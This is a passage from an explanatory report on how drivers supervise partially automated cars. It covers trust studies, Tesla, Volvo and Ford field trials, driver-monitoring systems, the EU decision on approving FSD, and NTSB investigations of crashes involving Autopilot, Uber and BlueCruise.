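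Wrong information can also make drivers slower to respond to good warnings. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, put a small talking robot in a simulated Level 3 car. Fifteen drivers had a robot that was always accurate, and another 15 had one that made false statements about an event roughly a third of the time. Drivers with the accurate robot took over faster when it asked them to. They were also more likely to take over if the robot gave its reasons only on request, but this finding rests on little data because drivers refused only nine of 240 requests.

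More trust improved the driver's response here because the driver was trusting the warning. Trust in a warning and trust in the car's driving can have opposite effects on safety. Owners who have learned to ignore needless alerts may ignore the next one too. But if they have learned to expect an alert every time, they may wait for one that never comes.

### What owners report

Owners trust their cars with some tasks more than others. In the survey of Level 2 users by Nordhoff and colleagues, 89% agreed that they trusted the car to keep its speed and distance, but only 72% trusted it to stay in the middle of the lane. Most said they watched the car's performance most of the time, and about 1% admitted to sleeping while it drove. The respondents were reporting on their own compliance with a legal duty, and many belonged to owners' clubs, so the true figures may be worse.

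In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation funded by insurers, surveyed about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three systems need a driver who watches the road, so treating any of them as self-driving is a mistake, however reliable it is. The survey didn't measure reliability, so it can't show whether users of the more reliable systems trusted them more.

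*(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to comparing a reliable system with an unreliable one. It reports interviews with 103 Tesla drivers, held between February and June 2022. All the drivers had Autopilot, which Tesla designed for motorways. About four in five also had FSD Beta, the early version of FSD (Supervised), which drove in towns and made frequent mistakes. One driver counted 43 disengagements on an 11-mile round trip.

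| What drivers described | Autopilot | FSD Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency, with eyes off the road | 46 | Not reported as a theme |
| Letting the mind wander, or falling asleep | 15 | Not reported as a theme |
| Driving hands-free for long stretches | 21 | 2 |
| More mental or physical work | Not reported as a theme | 25 |
| More stress | Not reported as a theme | 19 |

One driver said he had gone 44 miles on Autopilot without looking up. Others hung weights on the steering wheel so the car would detect a hand. With FSD Beta, drivers described gripping the wheel and holding their feet over the pedals, and several compared supervising it to minding a child. One estimated that he paid 80% of his normal attention with Autopilot and 200% with FSD Beta.

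Many of the same people used both systems, so personality alone can't explain the difference. Their accounts fit the idea that frequent mistakes keep drivers alert. Many also said Autopilot made them more aware of the traffic around them, because they no longer had to concentrate on staying in the lane. Even if that was true on some trips, some of these drivers may have read their email on others.

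Several other differences between the two systems could have produced the same answers. Drivers used Autopilot mainly on motorways, where little happens, and FSD Beta in towns. They had used Autopilot for 27 months on average and FSD Beta for eight, so they had less time to become complacent with FSD Beta. Tesla had given early access to FSD Beta to people with high safety scores and told them that their driving data would decide whether they kept it. Many regarded themselves as testers looking for faults. The interviewers also let people talk freely about much of their experience, so the counts include only those who brought up a subject.

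Even if reliability caused the whole difference, the interviews cannot show how quickly drivers relax as a system moves past the second of Koopman and Osyk's five stages. FSD Beta failed so often that it belongs in that stage, before the valley. One driver did say he had nodded off "using FSD" on long, empty roads, and Krikorian's more recent account of using FSD out of habit sounds more like the interviewees' descriptions of Autopilot than of FSD Beta.

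Drivers also carried their trust from one kind of road to another. In the interviews, 48 people described using Autopilot in places Tesla had not designed it for, such as town streets, roundabouts and unmarked roads. Some did not know its limits, while others were curious or had found that it seemed to work there. This is the lack of specificity that Lee and See describe, and it leads drivers to rely on the system where their past experience is least useful.

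### Names, promises and instructions

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that people base their trust on. *Performance* is what the machine has done, *process* is how it works, and *purpose* is what its designers meant it for. A year of driving without problems shows little about how a car performs in rare situations, and few owners can follow how its software reaches a decision. The remaining basis for trust is purpose, which most buyers first learn from the product's name and what the company says about it.

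A system's name can change what drivers expect of it before they use it. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five Level 2 systems. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with no more than 33% for each of the other names. The survey measured first impressions, and owners may correct theirs once they drive the car or read the manual. But an owner who believes that a car is "full self-driving" will see a first year without problems as confirmation, and may not discover the mistake for many more years.

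Tesla's written instructions have been far more cautious than the name "Full Self-Driving". Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues reproduce the email that the company sent to new users of FSD Beta. It warned that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", required hands on the wheel and constant attention, and added, "Do not become complacent." Users seem to have remembered the warning, because several interviewees used nearly the same words to explain why they kept watching. It also matched what they saw on the road every day. A driver who reads the same warning today and then drives 12,000 miles without a failure has less reason to believe it.

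The company's chief executive, Elon Musk, has sometimes told drivers something different. In December 2025, an X user asked him whether the latest version of FSD allowed texting at the wheel. He replied that it did, depending on the surrounding traffic. FSD (Supervised) was and still is a Level 2 system, and most US states ban texting while driving.

To text safely "depending on traffic", as Musk put it, a driver would have to know in which traffic the car will not fail silently during the next few seconds, which is hard to judge. By the engineers' standards, participants in the Twizy experiment misjudged the car in five of nine situations, and an owner who makes 120 left turns a year would need decades to learn how risky those turns are. The driver would also have to keep watching the traffic to notice when texting was no longer safe.

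## Drivers observed on the road, and the systems that monitor them

Musk's answer about texting leaves owners to decide when they can stop watching the road. Researchers can see how people make that decision by filming them in their cars on ordinary trips for weeks. The researchers don't stage failures, and dangerous ones are rare over a few thousand miles, so these studies cannot measure the miss rate. They show what drivers do between failures, when the risks are real and no researcher is in the car.

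### A month in a borrowed Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent 2017 Volvo S90 saloons to volunteers around Boston for four weeks. Each car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that adds steering within the lane and requires a hand on the wheel. After about 90 minutes of training, the volunteers drove the car as if it were their own.

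In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) reported on the first ten drivers. The longer they used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or the car's controls, or to take both hands off the wheel. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) reanalysed those ten as group A and added two more groups. The table gives the share of motorway driving time that each group spent on phones, controls, food, grooming and similar activities.

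| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it in the first two weeks, and more distracted with it in the next two. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. Reagan and colleagues think that groups A and B limited their distractions until they trusted the system, and that some drivers adapt much faster.

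The percentages for groups A and B come from very little driving. In the last fortnight, group A used Pilot Assist on motorways for about an hour and group B for about 36 minutes, so group B's 24.7% is about nine minutes of distraction. The researchers compared the two fortnights using odds, the time spent distracted divided by the time not distracted. With Pilot Assist, group B's odds rose 4.4-fold (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 15.8). Group A's odds rose 3.3-fold, but this could be chance because the interval, 0.96 to 11.2, includes 1, which would mean no change.

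Group A also had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of its time with Pilot Assist in the second fortnight, up from 0.5% in the first. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), a news release that the institute later corrected, gives a 17-fold increase since the start of the study. In the 2024 paper, the 17-fold difference is between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the same fortnight, and the increase since the first fortnight is about 9.6-fold.

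The drivers fall into three groups because Volvo dealers updated the cars' software during the trial. Before the first update, the automatic steering often dropped out in tunnels, on sharp curves and at exits without lane lines. After it, a researcher drove a familiar 60-mile route and found the automatic steering available almost the whole way. Group A drove before this update and group B after it, so group B had more dependable cars. Group B was also slightly more distracted than group A when using Pilot Assist in both fortnights, as the theory predicts.

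This comparison is the closest these trials come to testing whether drivers supervise a more reliable car less, and it is weak evidence. The groups contained different people, the difference between them is based on only minutes of driving, and group B almost never let go of the wheel. An icon also turned grey when the steering dropped out, so the update removed interruptions that drivers could see but may not have removed silent failures.

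Group C drove after a second update, which made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. The researchers had also recruited this group by motorway mileage and given them training that emphasised the system's benefits. Any of these changes could explain why group C used Pilot Assist much more and paid much less attention.

Reagan and colleagues do not conclude that Pilot Assist made driving more dangerous. Other things being equal, eating while the car steers should be safer than eating while steering by hand. That advantage could disappear if drivers eat much more often when the system is on, but the 139 hours of driving included too few crashes to show whether it does.

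### Six times as likely to look at a phone?

According to Krikorian's essay, an IIHS study found that drivers were more than six times as likely to look at their phones after a month with adaptive cruise control. Electrek's *Former Uber self-driving chief crashes his Tesla on FSD, exposes supervision problem* repeats the statistic.

The nearest figure in *Rinse and repeat* is for the ten drivers of group A, whose odds of *handling* a phone with adaptive cruise control on were 5.95 times as high in weeks 3 and 4 as in weeks 1 and 2 (confidence interval 1.75 to 20.3). Their odds of handling a phone while driving by hand also rose, almost fourfold, over the same period. In weeks 3 and 4, they handled their phones 1.1% of the time with cruise control on and 1.7% of the time without it.

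Group A used cruise control alone for only 0.9 hours on motorways in those two weeks. The sixfold increase is therefore based on about 36 seconds of phone handling, compared with around ten seconds earlier. Group C's odds of handling a phone with cruise control did not rise, and group B's drivers stopped doing it.

The claim may instead come from another trial by the same institutions, in which ten people drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control. IIHS's 2020 article reports that they were more likely to look at or pick up a phone with cruise control on than when driving by hand, though not to text, and that the difference grew substantially with experience. *Behavior Change over Time When Driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2022) also describes a ten-driver trial in which driver disengagement rose more with cruise control than without it. These results support Krikorian's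 claim of an increase, but not that it was sixfold. Drivers using adaptive cruise control still have to steer, so even a well-established sixfold increase would be weak evidence about FSD.

### Autopilot drivers who stayed vigilant

Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). They recorded 21 Teslas whose owners drove about 112,000 miles with Autopilot on, and examined nearly 19,000 occasions when Autopilot was switched off. For those that involved a tricky situation, they judged from the recordings whether the driver had responded adequately.

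Fridman and colleagues called this ability *functional vigilance*. It differs from the share of time spent looking ahead, and is arguably a more useful measure. IIHS would count a driver who glances at a phone on an empty motorway as distracted, even if the driver looks up before the next bend and misses no failure. The researchers found that drivers generally remained vigilant in this sense and did not seem to trust Autopilot too much.

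However, the sample of disengagements leaves out many of the failures that an inattentive driver would miss, because a disengagement happens only when the driver or the car acts. If Autopilot drifted over a lane line and back while the owner was reading, there would be no disengagement to examine.

The main objection to the study is that the cars needed their drivers too often. Those figures imply a disengagement at least every six miles on average. Many were routine, such as leaving a motorway, but an owner who takes over several times on each commute gets regular practice and reminders of what the car cannot do. These owners' vigilance is therefore little evidence of how they would supervise a car that needs help once a year.

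The result is compatible with the worry that a more reliable system could be less safe, because that can happen only if drivers supervised the earlier version very well. Fridman and colleagues provide some evidence that early Autopilot users did. Researchers would have to observe the same owners as failures became rarer to learn whether they kept supervising well.

Supervising partial automation can evidently be hard work for drivers who take it seriously. Reagan and colleagues describe experiments by McDonnell and colleagues, who recorded signs of drivers' workload on motorways. On a first drive, workload was about the same with partial automation as without it. After six weeks with the car, it was higher with the automation on than in manual driving, although on simple stretches it had fallen since the first drive.

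Studies of where drivers look are less encouraging. Morando and colleagues (2021) modelled glances around 290 occasions when Tesla drivers switched Autopilot off. Drivers looked at the road less before the switch than after it, and did not make up for this with longer looks ahead. In another 2021 paper, the same team reported much more hands-free driving among Tesla drivers than Reagan and colleagues saw in the Volvos. Drivers who look at the road less may still be looking enough, as Moray argued about the gauges, and the drivers in the 290 cases were attentive enough to take over. But looking less leaves a smaller margin if something goes wrong while they are looking away.

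### How a car checks its driver

If people supervise less as they get used to a system, carmakers can try to make them supervise more. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding windows of opportunity* that no car on the market can detect what its driver is thinking, so a driver monitoring system has to infer attention from something it can measure.

| Sensor | What it detects | What it can overlook |
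|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | A turning force on the wheel | A knee or a hanging weight that supplies the force |
| Touch sensor in the wheel rim | Contact with the wheel | A driver who holds the wheel and reads |
| Camera facing the driver | Direction of the eyes or head | A driver who looks ahead and thinks of something else |

Torque sensors can also fail to detect a driver's hand, because a hand resting lightly on the wheel exerts almost no turning force. The car may then warn someone who is holding the wheel and watching the road.

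When the sensor detects a problem, most systems start with a mild warning and escalate. In the 2020 Tesla Model 3 that Mueller and colleagues studied, Autopilot monitored the driver only through steering torque, although the car had a camera facing the driver. Its warnings escalated as follows:

1. A grey icon of hands on a wheel appeared on the central screen, with a written instruction and a flashing blue light, but no sound.

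2. The icon turned red, the light flashed faster and the car sounded one short tone, then two.

3. The tone became continuous, the car slowed down, and Autopilot locked the driver out for the rest of the trip.

The driver could stop the sequence by nudging the wheel or turning a dial on it. In sequences that went beyond the first stage, the silent stage lasted 13 seconds on average. At 70 miles per hour, the car covers more than 400 metres in that time, and a driver looking down at a phone may not know that a response is needed.

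Escalating the warnings gradually is a compromise. A loud alarm at the first sign of inattention would catch more distracted drivers, but it would also annoy attentive ones whenever the sensor was wrong, and might startle someone into swerving. If drivers ignore the warnings, the system slows the car and locks them out of the feature, because ignoring a flashing icon has no such consequence by itself.

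### Learning the timing of the reminders

Between 2021 and 2022, Mueller and colleagues followed 14 people for their first month with Autopilot. None had used partial automation before. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. Tesla changed Autopilot's warnings in a 2023 recall.

| Per 1,000 Autopilot miles (estimated) | Week 1 | Week 4 |
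|---|---|---|
| Reminders that stopped at the first stage | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated | 4.2 | 1.5 |

Drivers had learned to respond to reminders before the car made a noise, and had also learned what they could do between reminders. In the seconds around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. The share spent looking away from both the road and the screen rose by nine points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving. By the end of the month, drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder stopped.

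These changes could partly reflect which moments the researchers examined. They coded only the reminders and the ten seconds before and after each one, so they did not measure attention over whole trips. In the first week, drivers already had a hand on the wheel when 80% of the reminders began, compared with 43% in the fourth week. Most early reminders were therefore false alarms, and behaviour around them would look better than behaviour around later ones.

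False alarms do not explain everything, though, because drivers also seem to have let go of the wheel more often. If those shares hold for all first-stage reminders, the number that began with both hands off the wheel rose from about 52 to about 189 per 1,000 miles.

Some reminders may have briefly made supervision worse. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder but only 56% of the time during it, mostly because they looked at the screen where it appeared. A three-second reminder that takes the driver's eyes off the road seems a poor way to restore supervision, at least in the half of cases where the driver was already holding the wheel.

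The strongest sanction, a lockout, occurred only 16 times, 12 of them with the same driver, with nine in the first week and one in the last. Mueller and colleagues infer that slowdowns and lockouts deter serious misuse. That seems plausible, but four people are too few to establish it, and in eight of the nine lockouts where the video showed the driver's hands, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel when the warnings began.

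In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that if drivers learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every so often, they will do that. Monitoring quickly changed drivers' behavior, but drivers learned to do what the sensor measures. The value of monitoring therefore depends on how much of a driver's supervision the sensor can measure.

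### What Europe requires of the monitor

A camera measures more of the driver's supervision than a torque sensor does, and European rules now push manufacturers towards cameras. UN Regulation 171 sets minimum requirements for Level 2 systems in the countries that apply it. The car must check that the driver remains engaged, warn the driver if not, and escalate the warnings if the driver fails to respond. If the driver still does not respond, the car must bring itself to a controlled stop. If the driver repeatedly or persistently ignores the road, the car must disable the system for the rest of the trip.

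Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, cannot keep a car off the market, but a poor rating can embarrass its maker. In 2020 it introduced a grading for assisted driving that scores how well the system drives and how well it keeps the driver engaged, with the lower score limiting the overall grade. That year, Tesla's Model 3 scored very well for its driving but poorly for engagement, and received only a "Moderate" grade. Improving the automation alone cannot raise a grade limited by poor engagement, which is appropriate because safety depends on both the system and the driver.

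The monitor in the Munich simulator, which followed current rules, let drivers look away from the road for up to five seconds at a time and ten seconds in total in any half-minute. These limits are much stricter than a reminder to nudge the wheel, but a driver can obey them and still miss a lot.

Suppose someone looks away for just under five seconds in every fifteen. This driver never triggers a warning. If the driver has 1.7 seconds to act, as at the stop sign, and needs one second of looking to notice the failure and react, the driver will miss any failure that begins less than a second before a glance away, or during the first 4.3 seconds of it:

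(1 + 4.3) / 15 ≈ 35%

Drivers choose when to look away, and few would do so when approaching a stop sign, so they would miss fewer failures there than the calculation implies. The calculation fits better for failures that can happen anywhere, such as a sudden swerve. Even for those, a 35% miss rate is far below the 100% that a driver free to sleep might reach. A monitor that enforced these limits would therefore cap the share of failures missed because the driver was looking away.

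### Eyes on the road, hands near the wheel

No such cap applies to drivers who look at the road and still fail to act, as many did on the Swedish test track. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) reviews research on why people can look directly at an object and fail to process it. This happens particularly when their mind is on another task or the route is familiar. For example, drivers at T-junctions pull out in front of motorcycles after looking towards them.

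Experienced drivers can hold a lane using only their peripheral vision, and a camera may class them as inattentive while they do it. But they respond slowly to a car braking ahead when they drive this way, so the warning is usually justified.

A camera can show that a driver is in a position to see a hazard, but not that the driver has understood it or is prepared to take over. Having drivers steer now and then might keep them better prepared, because someone who has just corrected the car's position will find it easier to correct a mistake.

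When the driver turns the wheel a little, the automatic steering stays on in Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, but in Super Cruise and Autopilot it switches off and the driver has to reactivate it. IIHS asked 1,260 owners who regularly used one of these systems what they would do in various situations, according to Teslarati's *Drivers using ‘cooperative steering’ more likely to stay engaged*. Those whose system stayed on were 36% more likely than the other owners to say they would steer to one side of the lane when needed, and 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous.

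Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that people hesitate to intervene when they would have to switch the system back on afterwards. In terms of the earlier model, a system that stays on when the driver intervenes makes supervision less burdensome. That should help most with small doubts, such as whether the car has moved over far enough for a lorry, because the driver loses nothing by making a needless correction.

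The survey cannot show how much of the difference comes from the steering. Owners chose their own cars, and the brands also differ in what their makers promise and how they monitor drivers. ProPILOT Assist requires hands on the wheel, while Super Cruise does not. Respondents who said they would steer also might not do so in practice. The Volvo trial offers a little evidence from real driving, since the updates let drivers steer more before the automatic steering cut out. With Pilot Assist in the second fortnight, group C kept both hands off the wheel for only about four seconds at a time, compared with 11 in group A. But the second update had also strengthened the warnings. Group C also spent more of its time than group A on phones and other distractions, so returning hands to the wheel often does not guarantee that a driver is watching the road.

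### The European decision on FSD

European governments are now deciding whether this kind of supervision is good enough for FSD. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved the system on 10 April 2026. Eleven other EU countries have since recognised that decision, most recently Italy in November, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). The system is still unavailable in France, Germany and the remaining member states.

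EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. The 12 countries that already allow the system have 28.6% of the population. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that Germany's transport minister backs a fast approval. By Tesla Mag's count, adding Germany and France would bring the total to 14 countries and 62.4% of the population, just short of both thresholds.

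As of early December 2026, the member states have not voted. Their technical committee has discussed the system at two meetings, and the Commission has put it on the agenda for 15 December "with possible vote". According to Grassi in *Le système de conduite assistée de Tesla en Europe devra attendre*, a rejection would also invalidate the national approvals.

Much of the public argument is about speeding. Paul reports in *Tesla’s FSD Push In Europe Hits Another Snag* that France and Sweden have objected to the car being able to exceed the speed limit, and that Tesla agreed in September to restrict this to 10% over the limit. Matta (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD* that the Commission still wants changes on safety grounds.

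Outsiders cannot check how RDW assessed the car's driver monitoring. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that RDW approved the driver-assist system under Regulation 171 but sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

*Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*, in The News, summarises a Reuters investigation of data Tesla has shown regulators on recent driving with FSD. Tesla compared cars using FSD with manually driven ones, but the FSD cars covered only tens or hundreds of thousands of miles, too few to compare crashes. It compared hard braking, horn use and indicator use instead, and researchers told Reuters that some of these are poor signs of danger.

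The choice of drivers matters more for supervision. Tesla's own professional engineers drove the FSD cars, while ordinary owners drove the others. An engineer paid to watch for mistakes is more like the trained test drivers in Koopman and Osyk's analysis than the volunteers who borrowed a Volvo for a month. Even a perfect record from these engineers would not show how closely an owner in Milan or Rotterdam will watch after a year of uneventful commutes.

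## What crash investigations show

Some drivers have failed to catch a self-driving system's mistake in time, and investigators have reconstructed what they were doing in the seconds before the crash. In the United States, two federal agencies do most of this work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of individual crashes and makes recommendations, but does not assign blame. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects that affect many cars and can order a recall.

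Neither agency normally investigates a failure that a driver corrected. Digital Trends describes a Tesla driver who said that FSD had not slowed for a railway crossing in fog while a train was passing, and that he had swerved at the last moment. His case might have entered the official record if he had swerved a second later. Crash investigations can therefore show how a driver missed a failure, but not how often drivers miss failures, because that rate also depends on the failures they caught.

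### Tempe and Mountain View, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at 45 miles per hour, with an operator at the wheel to catch its mistakes. The sequence of events below combines the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) with accounts in Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot*.

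| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car detected Herzberg but did not identify her as a pedestrian |
| 5.6 to 1.5 seconds | The car kept changing its classification of her and restarted its tracking each time |
| 1.5 seconds | The car planned to swerve around her as if she were standing still |
| 1.2 seconds | The car recognised that a collision was imminent |
| About 1 second | The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, looked up |
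| 0.2 seconds | The car alerted the operator that it was slowing down |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Uber had designed the system to leave hard braking in an emergency to the operator. It had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, so the operator was the only backup.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. With the hard braking assumed in the stop-sign example, the operator could have waited about 4.2 seconds after that before braking and still stopped in time, though a person might not have seen Herzberg as early as the sensors did in the dark. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The human-factors consultant Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 3*, thinks that many ordinary drivers would have hit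 Herzberg too, because the light was poor and they would not have expected anyone to cross there.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor oversight of its operators, its lack of measures against complacency, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Fortune (2019) reports that the operator was watching a video, and that Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one person less than five months before the crash. According to Green, the operator said she was doing a task for work.

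Green attributes the driver's inattention to the car's record on that route, which she had already travelled 72 times. He cites a simulator experiment by Fu and colleagues in which people supervised a car that failed to detect some of the pedestrians crossing in front of it. The participants stayed alert, reacted quickly and avoided collisions. In other trials, the car braked for every pedestrian except the last, and most of the cars hit that pedestrian.

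If Green's summary is accurate, the car that failed once caused more collisions than the car that failed repeatedly, as the theory predicts. But this is only one experiment, and if everyone supervised the unreliable car first, tiredness may explain part of the difference. Uber's prototype is a poor example of a system that rarely fails, because it was still in development and the NTSB notes that a system in development can be expected to fail. Still, the operator may have found it reliable on this route, even if it was unreliable elsewhere.

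Five days after the Tempe crash, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane and into a motorway barrier in Mountain View, California. In the last three seconds, the car accelerated from 62 to about 71 miles per hour. The driver did not brake or steer, and was killed. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), which is mainly about two later crashes, calls the crash a clear example of intentional misuse, because the driver was playing a game on his phone.

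The NTSB distinguishes such misuse from unintentional disengagement, such as a wandering mind. A reminder could help a driver whose mind wanders, because that driver may be trying to supervise and failing. A driver who starts a game has decided that supervision is not worth the effort, as the effort model describes, and may treat the reminder as an interruption to get rid of.

### Two Fords and three stationary cars

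Both later crashes involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. In each, the Ford hit a stationary car at night at more than 70 miles per hour, and neither the driver nor the Ford's systems braked or steered before impact.

In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024, a Honda was stationary in the middle lane of a lit motorway. The NTSB could not determine why, though the Honda's driver, who died, had about four times the legal limit of alcohol in his blood. A Ford approached at 75 miles per hour, just after another driver had changed lanes to avoid the Honda. The Ford's driver could have seen the Honda clearly from 1,300 feet away, about 12 seconds before reaching it. He could have waited about 9.5 seconds before braking hard and still stopped in time, but he would have needed some of that time to realise that the Honda wasn't moving, because a stationary car looks much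 like a moving one from a distance.

The Ford driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The driver monitoring system warned him 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before impact that he had been looking away for at least five seconds. It then recorded where he looked in the last five seconds before impact.

| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked |
|---|---|
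| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road |

The car could have stopped in time only if braking began at least 2.4 seconds before impact. Between the start of the recording and that point, the driver looked at the road once, for 0.4 seconds. The NTSB cites a laboratory study suggesting that people often miss unexpected hazards in such brief glances. When only 1% of road scenes contained a hazard, participants missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards.

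The monitoring system classed the driver as attentive throughout these five seconds because a 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to reset its timer. In the last half-minute, he looked away for a total of 14 to 20 seconds, more than the ten that the monitor in the Munich simulator allowed. But another warning might not have helped much, since he had already received two and gone back to the screen.

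Eight days later, in Philadelphia, a 23-year-old woman was driving through roadworks at 72 miles per hour, where the limit was 45. A Toyota had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai had stopped behind it to help. Her Ford hit the Hyundai, killing both men.

The road gave her a clear view of the Hyundai for at least 524 feet, or about five seconds at her speed, so she had about 2.8 seconds to start braking hard. At the speed limit, she would have had about 6.5 seconds. Another car may have hidden the Hyundai for part of that time. That other car's driver swerved around the stopped cars and lost control, but the NTSB could not determine when she changed lanes, because the Ford's main recorder kept only two seconds of data before the crash.

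This time, the monitoring system recorded that the driver's eyes were on the windscreen for all of the last five seconds before impact. A photograph taken by its camera two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car. Whenever he looked at a phone held there, the system recorded him as looking at the road.

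She had also been drinking. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08. Newsday reports that prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and that the case was pending. Drinking and phone use can cause a crash in any car, so this case is weaker evidence about automation than the San Antonio crash.

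Both drivers gave accounts that the recordings contradict. The San Antonio driver told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road", and the Philadelphia driver told police that she was driving no faster than 64 miles per hour. Without the recordings, investigators might have had little evidence besides these accounts, and they needed Ford's help to read some of the recordings.

### A rare situation, not a rare fault

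The Fords did not malfunction. Above 65 miles per hour, BlueCruise's cruise control is designed not to slow for a stationary vehicle unless the sensors have previously detected it moving. Ford chose this because signs and bridges can register as stopped cars, and braking for those would be dangerous too. Ford also did not expect the separate automatic emergency braking system to recognise a stationary car reliably at motorway speeds in the dark. In Philadelphia, the sensors first registered the Hyundai as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, at the lowest confidence level.

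BlueCruise could therefore miss nearly every stationary car under these conditions and still have a low failure rate per mile, because drivers seldom encounter one in a motorway lane. The San Antonio driver's car had covered almost 12,000 miles, but he could easily have had no chance to discover this limit, however many of those miles he drove with BlueCruise. Ford warned in the manual that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but did not specifically mention stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 miles per hour.

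Better sensors would probably help in this situation whatever the driver was doing. In both crashes, the driver took no action, so automatic braking could only have reduced the danger. From September 2029, a new federal standard will require automatic braking in most new cars to avoid stationary vehicles at up to 62 miles per hour and at least activate at up to about 90. The NTSB calculates that braking hard from 146 feet away would have reduced the speed at which the car hit the Honda from 74 miles per hour to about 39. According to research it cites, the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at the higher speed and under 1% at the lower.

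The NTSB concluded that overreliance on BlueCruise led both drivers to stop paying attention. The evidence for this is indirect. In San Antonio, it consists of the driver's glances, the earlier warnings and signs that he understood how the system worked. But a driver can also stare at a navigation screen in an ordinary car. The reasoning is also partly circular, because the inattention is part of the evidence for the overreliance that is supposed to explain it. Dekker and Hollnagel raised the same objection about complacency. Still, a person steering by hand at 75 miles per hour could hardly look away for half of the last 30 seconds and stay in the lane, so BlueCruise at least made it possible to look away that much.

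When someone blames a Level 2 crash on an inattentive driver, Koopman suggests asking whether the monitoring system detected the inattention and whether the car then did anything to reduce the risk. In San Antonio, the system detected inattention twice and then stopped detecting it. In Philadelphia, it detected one long glance 26 seconds before impact but not the driver's probable phone use just before the crash. Both cars continued at more than 70 miles per hour.

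The NTSB recommended that Ford's monitoring systems add up short glances away from the road over a longer period and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight. One crash is enough to justify changes like these because it can reveal a gap in the design, no matter how often that gap affects drivers.

### Why nearly every driver in a crash report is distracted

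In every earlier Level 2 crash the NTSB investigated, the probable cause included inattention or distraction resulting from overreliance on the automation. This would happen even if nearly everyone supervised well, so it doesn't show that most people supervise badly most of the time.

Suppose drivers are inattentive 5% of the time, and they miss every failure when inattentive but only one in 1,000 when attentive. Out of 100,000 failures, they miss 5,000 while inattentive and 95 while attentive. If each missed failure causes a crash, about 98% of crash reports will describe an inattentive driver, although drivers were attentive 95% of the time.

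If a more reliable version of the car makes drivers inattentive 20% of the time, their miss rate rises from about 5% to 20%. But the share of crash reports that describe an inattentive driver rises only from 98% to 99.6%, a difference that an investigator reading a few dozen reports would not notice.

Investigators also cannot observe the same driver in a less reliable car. They can establish that the San Antonio driver was looking at a screen, but not whether he would have watched the road if BlueCruise had made a mistake every week.

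### The Autopilot recall

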